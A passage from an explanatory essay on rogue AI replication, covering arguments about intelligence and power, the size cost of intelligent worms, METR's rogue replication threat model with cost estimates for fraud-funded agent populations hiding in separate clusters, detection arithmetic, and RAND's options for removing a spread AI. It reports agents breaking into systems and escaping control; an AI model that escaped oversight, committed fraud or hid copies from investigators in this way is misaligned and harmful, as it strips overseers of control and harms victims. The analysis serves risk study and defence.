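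This weakens Yudkowsky's protein scenario without ruling it out. The AI would need to predict how its molecular machines would behave or get somebody to run many tests, and each extra order would give people another chance to notice. Grace thinks science might follow a similar pattern if people are already close to the limits of what anyone could do, with extremely fast progress only where thinking was the main bottleneck, and so not in medicine. She guesses that AI systems have a lot of room to do better than people, though she does not think this is obvious.

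Whether an AI could remove the limits that every unintelligent replicator faces therefore depends on the limit. Intelligence cannot remove the physical ones. Humanity has overcome many of the others, but doing so took billions of people and a great deal of equipment, and nobody has shown that an AI population without access to factories could do the same.

### Is intelligence the same as power?

Grace argues that people get most of their power from one another. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in the United States today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more because he has access to what millions of other people have discovered and built.

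Being somewhat cleverer than one person would probably not enable a machine to invent better weapons than a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace notes that adding the mathematician John von Neumann did not make the work quick. She also points out that elephants do not rule gnats, though they are more intelligent, and cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

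Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also distinguish capability from power and argue that human power comes from using tools. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor argued that even capable systems need people and institutions to make choices before they can wield real-world power. For example, an AI that writes excellent plans for a power station cannot run the station unless somebody connects the AI to the controls.

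People can use AI tools too. In Grace's example, an AI agent would make pictures much faster than a person could in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person with an image generator could in late 2022. If defenders have tools as good as a hostile agent's, the agent's advantage may be small. Employers may also prefer people with tools to AI agents because employers don't know the agents' goals.

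One reader of Grace's essay replied that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs will be better than a person with an AI, and will coordinate faster. Grace thinks AI systems will probably be better than people at coordinating and at using humanity's store of knowledge. They can also copy skills exactly, whereas each human has to learn them again. A small advantage may be enough to win a competition, but it would not help a side that started with far fewer resources.

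Some of Grace's evidence also has little bearing on a conflict. Elephants have not defeated gnats, but the two compete for little. Income measures how well people do in a society whose rules protect the less clever from the more clever, and a hostile agent would not follow those rules.

The strongest objection to Kapoor's point comes from 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes them as rejecting the notion of "AI itself as an agent in determining its future". Their view may describe how AI spreads through the economy, but it is harder to apply to agents that take access nobody offered. Intelligence had given the agents some power, but people still held far more, since the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and Hugging Face's staff locked them out.

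### What does intelligence cost a replicator?

A replicator that carries its intelligence with it has more to copy. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) compared the data and computing power that replicators need with what an AI might need. They estimated that human-level thinking takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, while a medical nanorobot that repairs cells might manage with 10⁶ to 10⁹. The nanorobot's computer could therefore be ten thousand to a billion times slower.

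The amounts of data differ even more:

| What has to be stored | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|
| The simplest software replicators | 16 to 808 |
| Human DNA, uncompressed | 6 × 10⁹ |
| A person's knowledge, in an estimate by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky | A few billion |
| The model that Palisade's agents copied most often | 10¹² |

Freitas and Merkle concluded that replicators were unlikely to carry an AI unless their designers specifically wanted one, and that those without AI would be much safer. They also thought that basic general-purpose replicators might arrive long before AI. Instead, AI came first. Language models can write programs and break into computers, while nobody has built gray goo.

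An intelligent worm would be slower than Slammer and easier to detect because it would be much larger. The weights in the last row are about 300 million times the size of Slammer's packet, and sending them to one machine can take longer than Slammer took to infect over 90 per cent of its targets.

A worm can avoid much of this burden by keeping its intelligence in one place, as the Toronto worm did with its shared pool of processors. But if defenders find the pool, they can disable every copy's reasoning. Giving each copy its own model removes this weak point, but it makes copying slower and leaves fewer suitable machines.

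An agent might also write and release small worms instead of copying itself. Each would be as quick and inflexible as Slammer, and when defenders stopped one, the agent could release another. People who write worms already do this, but an agent could perhaps do it much faster, and thousands of agents could work on different flaws at the same time.

### How large could a rogue population grow?

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described a loop of self-proliferation. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) explains that in this loop an AI system earns money, acquires resources, copies and improves itself, and uses the larger fleet to earn more. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR, examines how far such a loop could go. In their scenario, a capable model escapes human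 control, perhaps after somebody steals its weights or releases them publicly. Its copies earn money, at first through crimes such as email fraud, and spend it on processors. They hide in many separate clusters so that people who find one do not find the rest.

METR found no decisive barrier to a population of AI agents that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. This finding assumes that the agents can compete with human criminals, get past the identity checks of companies that sell computing power, and keep their clusters running.

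Money limits how many agents can run, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the agents take in $200 million a year and spend all of it renting processors at $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year each. They can rent about 11,400 processors. If each processor can run ten agents at once, the population is about 114,000. If the model is so large that ten agents need eight processors, the population is only about 14,000. A million agents would cost $1.75 billion a year in the first case and $14 billion in the second.

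These are not forecasts. Fraud would become harder as the agents ran out of easy victims and banks improved their checks, so income would level off, as growth does for any replicator that exhausts its food. The agents could grow further if they found legal work, but customers might want to know who was doing it. A shortage of chips would not stop a population of this size, because 11,400 is less than one in a thousand of the data-centre processors that Nvidia shipped in four years.

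By late 2026, laboratory experiments had demonstrated the break-ins and self-copying in METR's scenario. But no experiment had shown a population of agents earning enough to cover its costs against real competition or hiding from determined investigators.

Researchers also disagree about how small a dangerous model would be. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says such a model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster, because leading models are relatively small. Air and colleagues think the most capable models may need specialised equipment and much more hardware. If so, the agents best able to escape control might also be the easiest to find.

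### How hard would it be to remove?

Suppose a rogue population has 100 hidden clusters, and a search has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each one. A single search has only a 0.6 per cent chance of finding all 100, but authorities can search again. If they search every month and the survivors double in between, an average of five clusters survive the first search and grow to ten, and the second search leaves an average of half a cluster. The population will probably be gone within a few months.

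The result is different if the agents learn from being found. Once each search finds only 40 per cent of the clusters, the remaining 60 per cent double to 120 per cent of the original number, so the population grows by a fifth every month. Agents could plan ways to avoid being found, but selection might have a similar effect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies that are better at evading detection, earning money or resisting interference will replace the others. The outcome then depends on whether the agents adapt faster than the investigators.

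Air and colleagues point out that a population that has spread to other people's machines has no single off switch. *The Closing Window* adds that even if only a few people had received a dangerous model's weights, it would be extremely difficult to verify that none of them had made another copy.

In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the most extreme case, in which an AI has spread or soon will spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. He suggests that such an AI might survive without human maintainers, and he examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

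People could try to stop an expanding AI by exploding nuclear weapons in space, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would expose only about 100,000 square kilometres to a strong pulse, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the strength of the pulse's field to a tenth, and data centres might be well shielded. The pulses could also destroy the power grids that people needed to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

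Another option is to shut down the internet. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its root name servers, which help computers turn names into addresses, are based in the United States. But shutting down those servers might not cut off an AI, because many networks keep copies of the root records and the AI could store the numerical addresses it needed. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some routes would remain. A shutdown might contain the AI, but people would still have to remove it and coordinate that work without the internet.

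The last option is to fight the rogue AI with other software. One type, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread and use up the computing power that the AI needed. Another would hunt for copies of the AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks software is more likely to work than the other options, but calls it highly speculative. Tightly restricted hunting software might lose to a less restricted opponent, but giving it enough freedom to win might let it escape control too. It could, however, run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to use whatever processors it could find.

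Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so governments should concentrate on prevention and plan joint responses. He deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, as well as deterring the AI or bargaining with it. His study therefore shows how hard it would be to remove a powerful AI that had already spread everywhere, but it does not rule out effective action against a smaller population.

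Local measures would be the first response to agents like those of 2026. A cloud company can close an account, and an internet provider can disconnect a customer, if they know which one. In October 2025, RAND's *Infinite Potential* reported on an exercise in which participants had to recommend a US response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify who was responsible, because other countries' responses would depend on it. A government that mistook the agents for a foreign army's hackers might spend the first days threatening the wrong opponent while the agents kept copying themselves.
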